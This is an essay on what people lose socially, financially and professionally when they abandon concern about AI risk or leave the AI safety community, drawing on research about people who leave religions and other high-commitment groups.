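# What it costs to abandon concern about AI risk

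## What counts as leaving, and which community is left

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Much of it grew out of the worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe for humanity, and some people are worried enough to base their jobs or donations on it. Some of them later stop believing it. Others take up capabilities work, which aims to make AI systems more powerful or more widely useful, sometimes while they are still worried. People who make either change can lose friends, reputation, income or a place to live, and fear of those losses may keep others quiet about their own doubts.

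Nobody has good measurements of what people lose when they abandon concern about AI risk. The accounts from inside AI safety are mostly first-person essays, journalism and small sets of interviews. A much older literature covers people who leave religions and other demanding groups. How well its findings apply here depends on what sort of community AI safety is and what a person gives up by leaving it.

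### The AI safety community

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about 25 years ago, and research on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, grew from his writing. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many prominent researchers credit his essays on existential risk and his Harry Potter fan fiction with their decision to join the field. His essays on how to think more rationally, known as the Sequences, brought together the rationalist movement. Its main forum is LessWrong, where many alignment researchers also publish their findings. A smaller offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, admits authors only after they have earned "significant trust" from existing members, and working professionally in alignment is not enough.

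The community also grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. EA began with malaria nets, deworming programmes and kidney donation, and later made AI one of its main concerns. Its donors came to dominate AI safety funding, partly because they started so early and partly because US federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research. The best known of these funders, Coefficient Giving (until recently called Open Philanthropy), has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also the main funder of Transformer, a publication about AI, which makes Transformer's criticism of the field's insularity a little more notable.

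Most of this activity happens in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, especially Berkeley and San Francisco. People there often work, live and socialise with one another, and some in EA and rationalist circles do so exclusively. Transformer's reporter thought it would be hard to find a Bay Area safety researcher without close friends, colleagues or lovers in the same office or at a leading AI company. This impression comes from interviews rather than a count, but the sources who know the community best largely agree.

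By 2026, many people who once called themselves effective altruists described themselves only as people who work on AI safety. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that used to help people choose among causes, has shifted its strategy towards AI, and some local EA groups have taken neutral names. Different members cite the rapid progress of AI, the wish for broader political alliances, and the wish for distance from EA after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major EA donor. Meanwhile, applications to MATS, a training programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose roughly twentyfold in three years, so many newcomers have probably never belonged to either parent movement. A person can therefore leave EA without leaving AI safety. A newcomer who joined for an interesting job and kept her old friends also has less to lose by changing her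 mind than somebody who found a job, a flat and a partner through the same network.

### Belief, work and social circle

"Leaving AI safety" may mean changing beliefs, changing work or leaving the social circle. These often happen together, but not always, and some are much easier for other people to see. Someone may or may not be concerned about AI risk, and may or may not work on it, so belief and work alone give four possible positions.

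| | Safety work or neutral work | Capabilities work |
|---|---|---|
| **Still worried** | A programmer at an ordinary software firm who gives part of her salary to AI safety groups | An engineer who trains larger models at an AI company because he thinks cautious people should get there first |
| **No longer worried** | A researcher who now thinks catastrophe very unlikely and keeps her job testing models at a safety non-profit | A former safety researcher who has concluded that his old colleagues exaggerate the danger and joins a start-up that automates office work |

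Ozy Brennan, in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), calls a programming job plus donations to AI safety a common rationalist career. An engineer who worries about AI and still helps build it is less inconsistent than he seems. Leaders of AI companies publicly make the same argument, that the technology could be catastrophic and so responsible people should build it before irresponsible ones do. His former friends may reject this argument. They may also mistake him for an engineer who has stopped worrying, because the two careers look the same from outside.

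Knowing where someone works isn't enough to tell whether they have left, either. AI companies now do a large share of safety research, and most people would count someone who studies how to control models at such a company as doing safety work, though critics may say the research helps sell the product. In 2025, researchers left the forecasting group Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. Their new jobs were public, but people had to read the founders' writing to learn what they believed about risk.

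The doubter who stays at the safety non-profit is the hardest to see because only her beliefs have changed. She won't appear in any record of resignations, and if she keeps her doubts to herself, her colleagues will go on thinking of her as one of them. Counting visible departures to estimate how many people have abandoned concern about AI risk will miss her and wrongly include the worried engineer.

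Leaving the social circle is a third, separate change. Someone may move to another city for family reasons and stop reading LessWrong but remain as worried as ever, or may lose the belief and keep the same housemates. The losses that matter most in daily life probably come from this third change, while the public arguments are mostly about the first two.

### Three ways out, and the common fourth

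The sociologist David Bromley, who studied new religious movements, sorted contested departures by who gets to tell the story of the exit. He described three roles and linked them to the standing of the organisation the person leaves.

A *defector*, in Bromley's sense, negotiates the exit with the organisation's authorities, who grant permission and control the process. The account they agree on blames the person who leaves. The everyday word suggests a traitor, which is nearly the reverse. Bromley expected such exits from organisations that society respects. The historian of religion Momen (2007), in *Marginality and apostasy in the Baha'i community*, cites a man who had a relationship with a married woman and left the Baha'i faith after its local council told her to return to her husband. He said he still believed in the faith but could not live the way its members wanted him to. A safety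 researcher who tells her director that she has burned out, and leaves with everyone's good wishes, is close to a defector in this sense.

A *whistleblower* allies with an outside regulator and testifies about specific practices. The two describe the witness as acting from conscience and the agency as acting in the public interest. An example would be an employee who takes records of a skipped safety test to a government office. In AI, whistleblowers come more often from the companies than from the safety community, and they usually argue for more concern about risk.

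An *apostate* leaves in open conflict and joins a coalition that opposes the old group. Apostates tell a story of capture and escape that centres on how evil the organisation is. Momen's examples include a Swiss man who, after three years as a Baha'i, told his former fellow believers that they would have him as "an embittered enemy". Momen is himself a Baha'i writing about his community's critics, so his portraits of them call for some caution. Bromley expected apostates to come from groups that much of society already regards as dangerous, because organised opponents of those groups are ready to use their testimony.

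Most people who leave a group take none of these roles. The Italian sociologist of religion Massimo Introvigne adds the ordinary leave-taker, who loses interest, moves on and, if asked, remembers both good and bad. In 1999 he sent anonymous questionnaires to former members of New Acropolis, an esoteric movement, in France. Of the 120 who replied, 71.6% were ordinary leave-takers, 16.7% defectors and 11.7% apostates. Respondents may differ from those who didn't reply, and Introvigne has long argued that the press gives apostates too much weight. But Momen's material points the same way. He collected 66 exit statements from three websites, where one would expect to find aggrieved former members, and judged that only twelve of the writers had gone on to a sustained campaign.

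The people who write long public essays against the AI safety community they left are probably a small share of those who have drifted away. Scholars of religion have fought over whether to believe what former members say. Bryan Wilson, a leading sociologist of sects, urged researchers and courts to avoid apostates' testimony. Later researchers compared such testimony with the record in two court cases and found that most of it was credible, while current members had often lied.

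### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman offered a simpler scheme in 1970 that also covers people who have not left. Someone dissatisfied with a firm, a club or a state can leave (*exit*) or can complain and try to change it (*voice*). *Loyalty* is the willingness to stay with a group in spite of one's criticisms. Suppose a researcher at a non-profit comes to think that her colleagues' forecasts of imminent catastrophe are badly argued. She uses voice if she posts a detailed rebuttal on LessWrong, and exit if she takes a job in medical imaging. Loyalty keeps her at the non-profit for another two years before she does either.

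Exit carries little information. Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, a short teaching summary of Hirschman's book, points out that a person who leaves may have a complaint or may just have moved house. The researcher's colleagues can decide that she wanted a better salary. If she spoke up, they would learn what she thinks is wrong, but voice takes more effort and exposes her to more unpleasantness, so Hirschman thought that people tend to use it less when exit is easy. He later allowed for exceptions, such as East Germany in 1989, where mass departures moved people who wanted to stay to protest in the streets. Critics added that loyalty can produce silence, which is the possibility that matters most for a community whose members may doubt in private. Departures can also do damage by hardening the average belief of those who remain.

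One assumption in Hirschman's scheme needs changing before it fits AI safety. He began with customers, and treated exit as generally costless, except where loyalty is present, and voice as typically costly. That works for somebody who switches to another make of car, but much less well for a person whose employer, landlord and closest friends all belong to the group she has come to doubt. She also has a lot to lose by leaving, and if speaking up might lead to the same losses, her safest course is to say nothing and stay.

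### Whether "apostasy" is the right word

In the 1980s sociologists used "apostasy" for leaving a religion, particularly the religion of one's birth. By the late 1990s many had adopted Bromley's narrower sense, though some reserve the word for people who give up religion entirely. The philosopher Max Scheler's definition was narrower still. His true apostate takes up a new conviction only to fight the old one and "lives only for its negation". Hardly anyone who moves from AI safety to a capabilities team fits Scheler's description, and few fit Bromley's, since they join an employer rather than a campaign. The older, broader sense, publicly giving up a belief that defines a group one belonged to, is the useful one for AI safety. But the word still has religious connotations that many members of the community would resent, with reason.

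AI safety has no single doctrine. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024, that revealed more opposition to the standard views than the interviewer had expected. Seven experts accepted to some degree the classic story, in which an AI system with the wrong goals takes control, and two explicitly disagreed with it. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the day, and four expected something quite different. They also disagreed about the field's mistakes, though insularity was a common complaint. The sample is small, the interviews are old by the standards of AI, and nobody from MIRI, the institution with the firmest doctrine, took part. More importantly, everyone the interviewer approached already accepted, at least somewhat, that AI poses an existential risk. The interviews can therefore show that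 people who accept this premise disagree about nearly everything else, but not what happens to someone who abandons it.

The AI safety community has no membership roll apart from the accounts on its forums, no body that could expel anyone, and no formal rule for shunning people. The Baha'i faith, by contrast, keeps membership lists and has a formal category, the covenant-breaker, for people who attack its leadership or try to split it. It forbids other Baha'is to have contact with them. But Momen estimates that the Baha'i authorities have used this sanction on no more than a handful of people in over two decades, so most people who leave never face it. People can also avoid one another without any rule. Brennan reports that members of organisations in bad standing with other rationalists, such as the research group Leverage, had to justify or apologise for their work at parties, went to fewer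 of them, and lost touch.

### Is AI safety like a high-commitment group?

A high-commitment group asks a lot of its members and often gives them friends, work and a purpose in return. The best argument for comparing the AI safety community to such a group is that parts of it supply all three at once. At Leverage, the extreme case, researchers lived together, mostly dated one another, and relied on the organisation for meals, transport, therapy and handling their post. Brennan writes that some who left found themselves helpless in the wider world. Leverage was one of perhaps half a dozen small groups around the rationalist movement with very strange beliefs. Some of these groups were harmless, but one, the Zizians, has been linked to six violent deaths.

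The stakes of the belief have the same effect. To someone who thinks human extinction may be a few years off, other careers can seem pointless. Brennan argues that people who lack the skills for AI safety work then attach themselves to any project that might help, and that the unlucky ones end up in a dysfunctional group. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models, told Transformer that academics outside the field used to view it with the suspicion they would have of somebody "trying to recruit you to their religion".

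Brennan nevertheless finds the rationalist community as a whole "remarkably functional", with its share of gossip and a lot of mutual support. Brennan is a member and spoke to only ten people connected with these groups, some of them personal acquaintances, so this good opinion of the whole should count for less than the unflattering detail about its parts. That detail does support distinguishing between groups, since those that went wrong tended to spend very long hours on the psychology of their own members, while those that learned to program or wrote papers for outside readers mostly stayed healthy. The community also lacks a leader of the usual kind. Yudkowsky has kept his distance from community-building, discourages social isolation and, in Brennan's account, surrounds himself with people who disagree with him.

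Some of the overlap is also ordinary. Academics marry each other so often that the difficulty of finding two posts in one city is known as the "two-body problem", and people don't consider physics a cult for that reason. The central belief is also a claim about a technology, which engineers and computer scientists now debate in public, so someone who gives it up can find many respected people outside the community who agree with them. An engineer who leaves AI safety for a capabilities team may well get a raise, while someone who leaves a small sect may have to build a new life from nothing.

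The comparison with leaving a religion therefore holds for one mechanism and fails for most others. AI safety does not enforce a doctrine, so predictions that depend on enforcement should not carry over. The research on leaving religions is useful where a person's friends, income and home all depend on people who share one belief, because the losses come from that overlap and don't require an enforced rule. It applies fairly well to a researcher who lives in a Berkeley group house and whose grant comes from her housemate's employer, but very little to a programmer who lives in another city, donates every December and could stop without anyone noticing.

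## How friends, work, money and housing become tied to one belief

In *Sacrifice and Stigma* (1992), the economist of religion Laurence Iannaccone modeled how belonging to a group becomes hard to give up. He devised the model to explain why churches and communes with strange rules and heavy demands do so well, and he extended it to nonreligious groups.

### Why strict groups keep their members

The model starts from the club good, a benefit that members produce together and only members enjoy. A hymn sounds better when the rest of the congregation sings properly, and a church can help people through illness only if enough members will cook and drive. Each member's benefit therefore depends on how much the others contribute.

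This allows free riders, who enjoy the singing and the help but give little back. When there are many of them, the average effort falls and everyone gets less, including the people doing the work. A church can't easily exclude free riders because it can't see who is sincere.

A religious group can see whether someone wears the right clothes or turns down a drink. Iannaccone and Berman, in *Religious extremism*, explain that demands like these put off half-hearted people, for whom the benefits aren't worth the trouble. The demands also make it harder to take part in life outside the group, so the people who do join spend more of their time inside it. For example, someone who may not drink, dance or go to the cinema has more reason to go to a church supper.

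A pointless rule can leave a group's keen members better off, as in this invented example. In a congregation of ten, five keen members put in 10 hours a week each and five half-hearted members put in 2, so the average is 6. Everyone gains 3 points for each hour of average effort and loses 1 point for each hour of their own. The keen members end up with 18 − 10 = 8 points each and the half-hearted with 18 − 2 = 16. Then the church bans parties. The ban would take 30 points from each half-hearted member, so they leave. The keen members, who rarely went to parties, lose only 5 points each. Average effort rises to 10 hours, and each keen member now gets 30 − 10 − 5 = 15 points.

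The ban produced nothing, yet the five who stayed each gained 7 points and would now lose 15 points by leaving instead of 8. Another part of the loss builds up more slowly. Everyday Sociology Blog's *Strict vs. Lax Churches* (2008) explains that this happens because people who have spent years in a strict church have invested a lot in it and have few ties outside. Economists call some of that investment religious capital, meaning the skills and knowledge that help a person fit into one particular church but are of little use in another.

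Much of the evidence fits the idea that strict churches have more devoted members. *Why Churches Need Free-riders* (McBride, 2014) compares American denominations using survey data from 1987 to 1989. Members of six strict denominations gave their church 3.4% of their income on average, against 2.2% in six others. In 1988, members of the strict denominations gave their church an average grade of 3.19 out of 4 for meeting their spiritual needs, against 2.82 in the others. People choose their churches, so these figures can't show that strictness causes devotion, and some denominations had only a handful of respondents.

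*Endogenous Group Formation via Unproductive Costs* (Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues, 2013) reports a laboratory experiment in which volunteers could each keep money or put it into a shared pot. Players could choose to join groups in which the money they kept earned less. Free riders tended to avoid those groups, and the players who joined put more into the pot and ended up better off, though no ideology united them.

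McBride objects that real churches screen much less thoroughly than this. Nearly 8 million Jehovah's Witnesses preach door to door each month, and a similar number of people attend their meetings without doing so. Mormon bishops arrange home visits for members they know contribute little. McBride argues that churches need some free riders, because newcomers have to enjoy the benefits for a while before they contribute. AI safety's training programmes look like the same sort of investment, since they spend money and mentors' time on people who may never join the field.

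### Exit cost as a sum

The model suggests a simple formula for what a person loses by leaving. For each good she gets from the group, take its value to her inside and subtract the value of the best replacement she could find outside. Then add up the results:

$$C = \sum_i \left(V_i^{\text{inside}} - V_i^{\text{outside}}\right)$$

A good she can fully replace adds nothing to the cost, however much she enjoys it. If the replacement is better, the term is negative and lowers the total.

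Two people with the same belief can lose very different numbers of friends by abandoning it. As an illustration, suppose two members of the community each have 12 close friends. Ten of the first member's friends are inside the community, but only two of the second member's are. If each inside friendship has a 0.5 chance of lapsing when the member leaves, the first member would lose five friends on average and the second would lose one.

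The averages don't show the whole difference. If the friendships lapse independently, the first member has a chance of about 1 in 1,000 of losing all ten. But friends in a close circle may follow one another's lead. In the extreme case, where all ten stay or all ten go, the chance of losing everybody is 1 in 2, although the formula still gives an expected loss of 5. Someone wondering whether to leave would probably find this case more frightening.

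Nobody has measured how likely people are to lose friends when they stop worrying about AI risk, and the probability may be close to zero for people whose friends don't much care what they think about AI. Every other possible loss in the sum should also be weighted by its probability, because changing one's mind doesn't always mean losing work, money or housing. A researcher who stops worrying but stays at her safety non-profit keeps her salary until she, or someone else, acts on her change of mind.

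Adding up the losses separately also leaves out how they can make each other worse. A person who loses her job can usually rely on her friends and stay in her flat while she looks for another. If one person is her housemate, colleague and closest friend, one quarrel can damage all three relationships, and she has to replace them at the same time.

### Friends

The best data on connections come from the EA Survey, which covers everyone in effective altruism, including people not concerned about AI. In 2019 its organisers asked respondents how many people in the EA community they would feel comfortable asking for help or advice on EA topics. The most common answer was none, followed by one or two. But 60.7% of the most engaged respondents said more than ten. The figure was 13.7% at the second-highest of the five engagement levels and under 2% below that.

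The top step of that scale is for heavily involved people, such as those who run a group full time or work for an EA organisation. The next is for people who go to the conferences or apply for career coaching. Going by these figures, large networks belong mostly to people for whom EA is close to a job, and are rare even among keen participants. Either could be the cause, since people make contacts at work and also find work through their contacts.

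We can't use these figures to place anyone in the 12-friends example. A person one would ask for career advice may not be a friend, and the organisers didn't ask how many such people respondents had outside EA. A Berkeley researcher with fifteen contacts in the community may have thirty more from university and her climbing gym. The organisers have since cut the question for lack of space, so we can't use the survey to check whether the gap between engaged and casual members has grown.

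Later editions do show that personal contact matters. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, 38.7% of respondents put personal contacts among the largest influences on their ability to do good, more than chose any other factor. Personal contacts were also the most common negative influence on people's involvement, at 13.2%. They were the only factor listed that a majority of respondents said had affected, for better or worse, whether they stayed engaged. In 2022, when the question covered only the previous 12 months, personal contact came top again with 40.9%. Respondents who prioritized the long-term future, the part of EA where most concern about AI is found, chose it more often than those focused on present-day problems.

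These findings come only from people who were still involved enough to answer the survey. Rethink Priorities warns that anyone whose contacts had driven them away would be less likely to respond, so the 13.2% is probably too low. For the same reason, the survey can't show how many friends people lose when they leave, only how much friends matter to those who stay.

### Jobs and grants

Over the past decade, wealthy technology donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on non-profits and grants urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that this spending created a pipeline of people into AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. A doubter who leaves a safety non-profit therefore has other places to work, but if she moves to a think tank, her new colleagues may have come through the same pipeline.

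The donations come from a few donors, of which Coefficient Giving is the best known. *Sam Bankman-Fried and the Moral Emptiness of Effective Altruism*, an opinion piece written for The New Republic just after FTX collapsed in 2022, gave the cynical view that EA was really about two donors, Bankman-Fried and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds Coefficient Giving. This was an exaggeration, since smaller funders existed, but one of the two main sources of money did disappear within days. The piece also raised the possibility that EA would have to return some of the money it had received from Bankman-Fried.

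Current funding shares are harder to establish, partly because AI companies now pay for a lot of safety research themselves. An engineer who studies how to monitor AI models can work for one of these companies, a university or a government institute. Someone who writes about how a superintelligent system might deceive its makers has perhaps two or three possible funders, all of whom fund the work because they fear that outcome. Even if the two earn the same, the second person's funding is much harder to replace.

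The second person can lose her income even if no funder punishes doubters. If she stops believing that AI could cause a catastrophe, she can't honestly apply for another grant to prevent one. Rent and savings then give her a reason to put off deciding what she believes, or at least telling her funder.

Money from outside a group also changes who joins it. Iannaccone and Berman argue that subsidies destabilize a strict group by attracting people who haven't made the sacrifices membership requires, unless the group raises its demands to match. They cite research on ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel during three decades of growing support from the state and donors abroad. Over that period, men extended their religious study by a decade and their wives had two more children on average, while other Israeli Jews were having fewer.

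AI safety got the subsidy without demanding more of its members, and some of them noticed the results. In early 2023 an organiser of a large shared office in Berkeley complained that many newcomers to EA had no deep passion for doing good and were looking for an interesting, well-paid job among pleasant people. This is a complaint about free riders. The model predicts that as half-hearted members dilute a group, everyone in it gets less from the others and so has less to lose by leaving. An ordinary member of a professional field with many such newcomers should therefore lose less by leaving than the few dozen enthusiasts who came first would have.

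### Houses and desks

Reporters have described the shared housing, but nobody has counted it. Marantz (2024) writes in the New Yorker report *Among the AI Doomsayers* that people worried about AI often find each other online and end up in Bay Area group houses, where some raise and home-school their children together. According to The New York Times' *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (2025), rationalist group houses have also appeared in New York and Boston, and the movement has held meetings in Britain, the Netherlands and Australia. Its de facto headquarters is Lighthaven, a gated complex in a former hotel in downtown Berkeley. Huet's Bloomberg Businessweek report, *Silicon Valley's Obsession with the AI Apocalypse* (2023), placed effective altruism in a wider web of tech industry "thinking, funding, living, zealotry" and covered allegations of abuse. Such press reports favour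 the most unusual households, so they are better evidence that these houses exist than of what a typical one is like.

Some of this has little to do with belief, and people with no views on AI also live in shared houses. Asterisk's *Better Living Through Group Chemistry*, based on interviews with more than a dozen residents and leaders of such houses, points to the Bay Area's very high rents and its old Victorian mansions with plenty of bedrooms. Those rents also make a room in a friendly house harder to replace. If a doubter pays $1,200 a month for a room and the cheapest tolerable flat nearby costs $2,400 (again, invented figures), the housing term is at least $1,200 a month, not counting the loss of her housemates' company or her children's friends in the house.

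The households can include both people who make AI safer and people who make it more powerful. A Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima describes a Bay Area group house, around the time of OpenAI's launch in 2015, where future founders of the AI company Anthropic lived with the founder of a philanthropy that promoted EA. In a circle like that, somebody could move to an AI company and keep her room, so taking the job may have put less at risk than an outsider would guess.

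The cost of shared workspace is easier to estimate because one case is well documented. Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, opened offices in Berkeley in August 2021 for people working on existential risk, EA and rationalist projects. Each month it spent about $70,000 on rent, $35,000 on food and drink and $5,000 on contractors. It estimated that 500 to 600 people used the offices, including guests, and three organisations had their main office there. At the end of January 2023 it told members that the offices would close on 24 March.

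Lightcone's head told members why their shared office was closing. He was still worried about AI, but his trust in the wider community had been falling for some time, and fell much further after FTX collapsed. He was no longer sure that helping the community grow was good for the world. Because one man had changed his mind about the community, other people lost their desks, their lunches and the colleagues at the next table, with eight weeks' notice. Lightcone offered to introduce members to the landlord, who charged between $1,000 and $6,000 a month for an office, depending on its size, which is a fair estimate of what the desks were worth on the open market. The colleagues were harder to replace, though perhaps less so than one would expect, because the organisers also said that members had invested little in one another and did much of their socialising elsewhere.

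### Reputation

Iannaccone and Berman count knowledge of who is reliable among the things that sects supply. A poor member who would struggle to prove her honesty to a bank can get fellow members to vouch for her. The Alignment Forum's admission rule does something similar in AI safety, and in a field this small a personal recommendation probably matters a lot. A reference from a well-known alignment researcher might settle a hiring decision at another safety organisation but be of no use at a hospital. Someone who leaves the field loses the value of that reference even if the researcher still praises her.

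Invitations to workshops, retreats and parties work in much the same way, except that they need renewing. In October 2022 the head of Lightcone wrote that he had been worrying about being excluded from important events and inner circles, although he was generally well informed. He also regretted giving in to social pressure to keep interesting but slightly awkward people out of the offices. This is one person's account, written when he was gloomy about nearly everything. Still, if someone who controlled access to the offices had this worry, a newcomer who doubts the central belief has reason to share it. In the 2020 EA Survey, about a quarter of respondents described something that held back their impact, and the lack of a professional or EA network was the second most common answer.

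There seems to be no research on whether safety organisations write weaker references for people who have changed their minds, or stop inviting them to events, so this part of the assessment is inferred from how small fields usually work.

### Where the model fits badly

AI safety has only loose, informal equivalents of a strict church's dress code or ban on alcohol, such as moving to an expensive city, learning a private vocabulary and holding a belief that outsiders find odd. That belief has become much less of a burden now that the heads of AI companies talk about catastrophe themselves. Members can keep ordinary friends without much embarrassment, which strict churches try to make difficult.

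If AI safety researchers prevent a catastrophe, a person who quit the community will survive along with everyone else, so the community's main product isn't a club good either. Anyone can also read LessWrong for free. A believer who leaves a strict church, by contrast, may think she is giving up salvation, which the church offers only to the faithful. Someone who leaves the AI safety community risks losing only the by-products of working on the problem together, many of which are available elsewhere.

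Outside opportunities are a bigger problem for the comparison. Iannaccone and Berman predict that strict groups will appeal most to people with low wages or little education, because they give up least by joining, while people with better prospects will prefer groups that ask for less. Most AI safety researchers have excellent prospects. A machine-learning engineer would probably earn more by moving to capabilities work, and a large enough raise would also pay for a flat of her own. But someone who left university to organise a local group, or who has spent six years on a theory that only other alignment researchers read, has far fewer potential employers.

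A programmer who lives in another city and only donates has little to lose by changing their mind. The 2019 survey suggests that such members are common, since the usual number of contacts was zero, so probably only a minority would lose a lot. But the respondents with the biggest networks were also the most likely to work for EA organisations or run its groups, so newcomers disproportionately learn what the community believes from the people with the most to lose by changing their minds.

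## What happens to people who leave

People often leave over months or years, although adding up what they would lose makes leaving look like a single decision. Helen Rose Fuchs Ebaugh, a sociologist and former Catholic nun, studied how people leave in her influential book *Becoming an Ex* (1988). She interviewed 185 people who had given up a role that used to define them, including divorced people, retirees, former doctors and police officers, ex-convicts, ex-alcoholics, mothers without custody of their children, transsexual people and other former nuns. She concentrated on exits that people chose, which suits AI safety, where nobody has the power to expel a member.

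### From first doubts to a new identity

The first of Ebaugh's four stages is doubt. *Role Exit stage one* (Macleod, 2015), a designer's summary of Ebaugh's work, describes how people hint at their doubts to friends or colleagues. The process can stop there if the friends or colleagues talk the doubts down. If they encourage the doubts, the person starts to question other parts of the role and sees later events as further evidence against it.

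It therefore matters who hears a person's first doubts. Suppose a researcher says over lunch that she finds a famous forecast of AI catastrophe unconvincing. Alignment researchers will probably give her counterarguments, while old university friends may just agree with her. The alignment researchers needn't put any pressure on her, and they may be right. But if she always eats with them, she will hear many more good reasons to keep believing than to stop.

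In the second stage, people look for something else to do or be, and this goes faster for those whose skills are in demand elsewhere. The third stage is a turning point that triggers the final decision. In the last stage, people build an identity as an "ex", which differs from never having had the role.

Ebaugh interviewed people who had already left, so we can't tell from her work how many others had first doubts, mentioned them to a friend, were reassured and stayed. *Leaving Religion* (LeCount, 2017) compares her four stages with the experiences of people leaving a religion, using 610 online survey responses and 17 interviews. The main reasons for leaving included logic and religious rules, so either an argument or an unhappy experience can start the process.

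### Former Jehovah's Witnesses

Much of the research on life after leaving a strict group concerns Jehovah's Witnesses, who believe that Armageddon is near and that faithful members will survive it. Congregation elders can expel a baptised member for offences such as smoking or sex outside marriage. Other Witnesses, including close relatives, must then shun that person. Many people still leave. *Grieving the Living* (Ransom, Monk and Heim, 2021) cites a 2014 survey of more than 35,000 Americans in which 66% of those raised as Witnesses no longer identified as Witnesses.

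Ransom and colleagues interviewed six former Witnesses in Britain whose friends or relatives were shunning them. They found four through Facebook forums, and the interviewer already knew the other two. The interviewer had grown up as a Witness and left five years earlier, which probably helped people to talk and may have influenced what they said.

Two of the women independently compared leaving to a plane crash that had killed everyone they knew, except that the victims were still alive and getting on with their lives. One of them had attempted suicide twice, and the other said she had nearly drunk herself to death. Two people were relieved at first that they no longer had to live up to the rules, but later felt lonely. Some found help in online groups of other former members, who understood without needing an explanation.

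The four people the elders had expelled generally found leaving harder than the two who chose to go. A man who left with his mother and brother lost his father, his sister and his grandparents, but he went on to attend two universities and said he felt free. Those who grew up in the faith also struggled more with their identity than the two who joined as adults. One of the adult converts had worked as a senior nurse throughout and said the hospital made her feel valued. Six people are too few to establish these patterns.

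The nurse's story also shows how slow the process can be. She had become convinced that the world would end in 1975 and grew suspicious when it didn't, but she didn't leave for another 18 years. Her son started shunning her 18 years after that, in 2011.

*Living Between Two Different Worlds* (Björkmark, Nynäs and Koskinen, 2021) reports on interviews with 18 people who had left strict religious groups in Finland. Seven were former Jehovah's Witnesses and five were former Laestadians, members of a revival movement within the Lutheran church. Fourteen of the 18 had belonged since birth, and fourteen had left voluntarily. Almost all mentioned anxiety. Some said they felt like immigrants who had to learn everything about their new country, and many felt for a while that they belonged to neither world. Ebaugh had described the same feeling in former nuns.

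One interviewee asked, "why did I give my whole youth and all my years away". But interviewees also described joy, and one called leaving the most satisfying thing they had ever done. Those who joined as adults often still had friends and family outside the group to support them, but they also blamed themselves for joining, which people born into a group have less reason to do.

Most of these 18 people came to the study through an organisation called Support for Victims of Religions. The researchers deliberately looked for people who had found leaving hard, and they say their results don't generalise to other groups. Four of the six British interviewees came from Facebook forums. Ordinary leave-takers, who made up most of the former New Acropolis members in Introvigne's survey, have little reason to join a victims' organisation or an ex-member forum. So these interviews are good evidence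 of how bad leaving can be, and fair evidence of what makes it worse, but they can't show how often it goes badly.

Other interview studies have similar limits. Grendele, Flax and Bapir-Tardy interviewed 21 former Witnesses who had been shunned, and grouped their accounts under loss and rebuilding the self, which for some included regaining independence. Luther's *What Happens to Those Who Exit Jehovah's Witnesses* (2022) is based on interviews with ten. *Exiting Jehovah's Witnesses*, a conference abstract that seems to describe the same project, lists lower earning potential, worse mental health and less satisfaction with life among the long-term effects. Members had also got used to informing on one another, and some who left distrusted the Witnesses and everyone else long afterwards.

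### Health after leaving

National surveys partly avoid the recruiting problem, since they also reach people who left without joining an ex-member group. The sociologists Scheitle and Adamczyk compared people's self-rated health using the General Social Survey, which has surveyed American adults since 1972. People who grew up in a strict group such as the Witnesses or the Mormons and stayed in it reported better health than people who stayed in other religious traditions. People who left strict groups were more likely to report poor health than people who left other groups.

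This fits the idea that a strict group gives its members more, so they lose more by leaving. Or ill people may find it harder to keep up with the group's demands and so be more likely to leave. The survey generally drew a new sample each time during the period Scheitle and Adamczyk studied, 1972 to 2006, so they couldn't check whether anyone's health had got worse after leaving.

*Health trajectories of individuals who quit active religious attendance* (Jokela and Laakasuo, 2023) combined four American studies with 6,592 participants who had attended services at least monthly and later stopped. It tracked their depressive symptoms, well-being, self-rated health, weight, smoking, heavy drinking, cannabis use and lack of exercise over ten years. None of these got worse after people stopped attending.

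The two results are compatible. Most of the people Jokela and Laakasuo followed had probably never belonged to a strict group, and someone who stops going to church can keep her faith and all her friends. Leaving a strict congregation may harm people's health, but leaving an ordinary one doesn't seem to. Most people who drift away from AI safety are probably more like lapsed churchgoers than former Mormons.

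### Habits that outlast belief

People who stop believing keep some of what their group taught them. *Religious residue* (2021), by the psychologist Daryl Van Tongeren and his colleagues, reports three studies of this effect in people who left a religion. The first surveyed 3,071 people, about 21% of them formerly religious, in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong. According to *People who have lost their religion show "residues" of religious past* (Young, 2020), currently religious people in all three places rated themselves the most helpful towards others, followed by formerly religious people and then people who had never been religious.

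The second study also tested behaviour. Its 1,626 participants, split equally between currently, formerly and never religious people, could give part of their payment to Save the Children. The currently religious gave the most, the formerly religious gave less, and the never religious gave the least. Participants could also volunteer to fill in another short survey. Among those who agreed, the currently religious gave more time than either of the other groups, so the residue didn't clearly show up in this measure.

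The third study used yearly surveys of 31,604 voters in New Zealand. In any one year, people were much more likely to lose their religion and keep volunteering than to lose it and stop.

Young points out that participants in the first two studies began by answering questions about religion, which may have made current and former believers behave more generously. Van Tongeren thinks this is unlikely because participants answered many other questions too. The New Zealand result may also be explained by volunteering never having had much to do with religion. But unlike the Witness studies, none of these studies relied on people who had sought out an ex-member group. If something similar happens in AI safety, former members will often keep giving to charity, estimating probabilities and asking whether their work does any good, and an observer may not notice that they have left.

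### Infatuation, doubt and distancing

Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, has described disillusionment with effective altruism as a process with three phases, which she calls infatuation, doubt and distancing. She based this on her own experience and that of at least a handful of people she knows.

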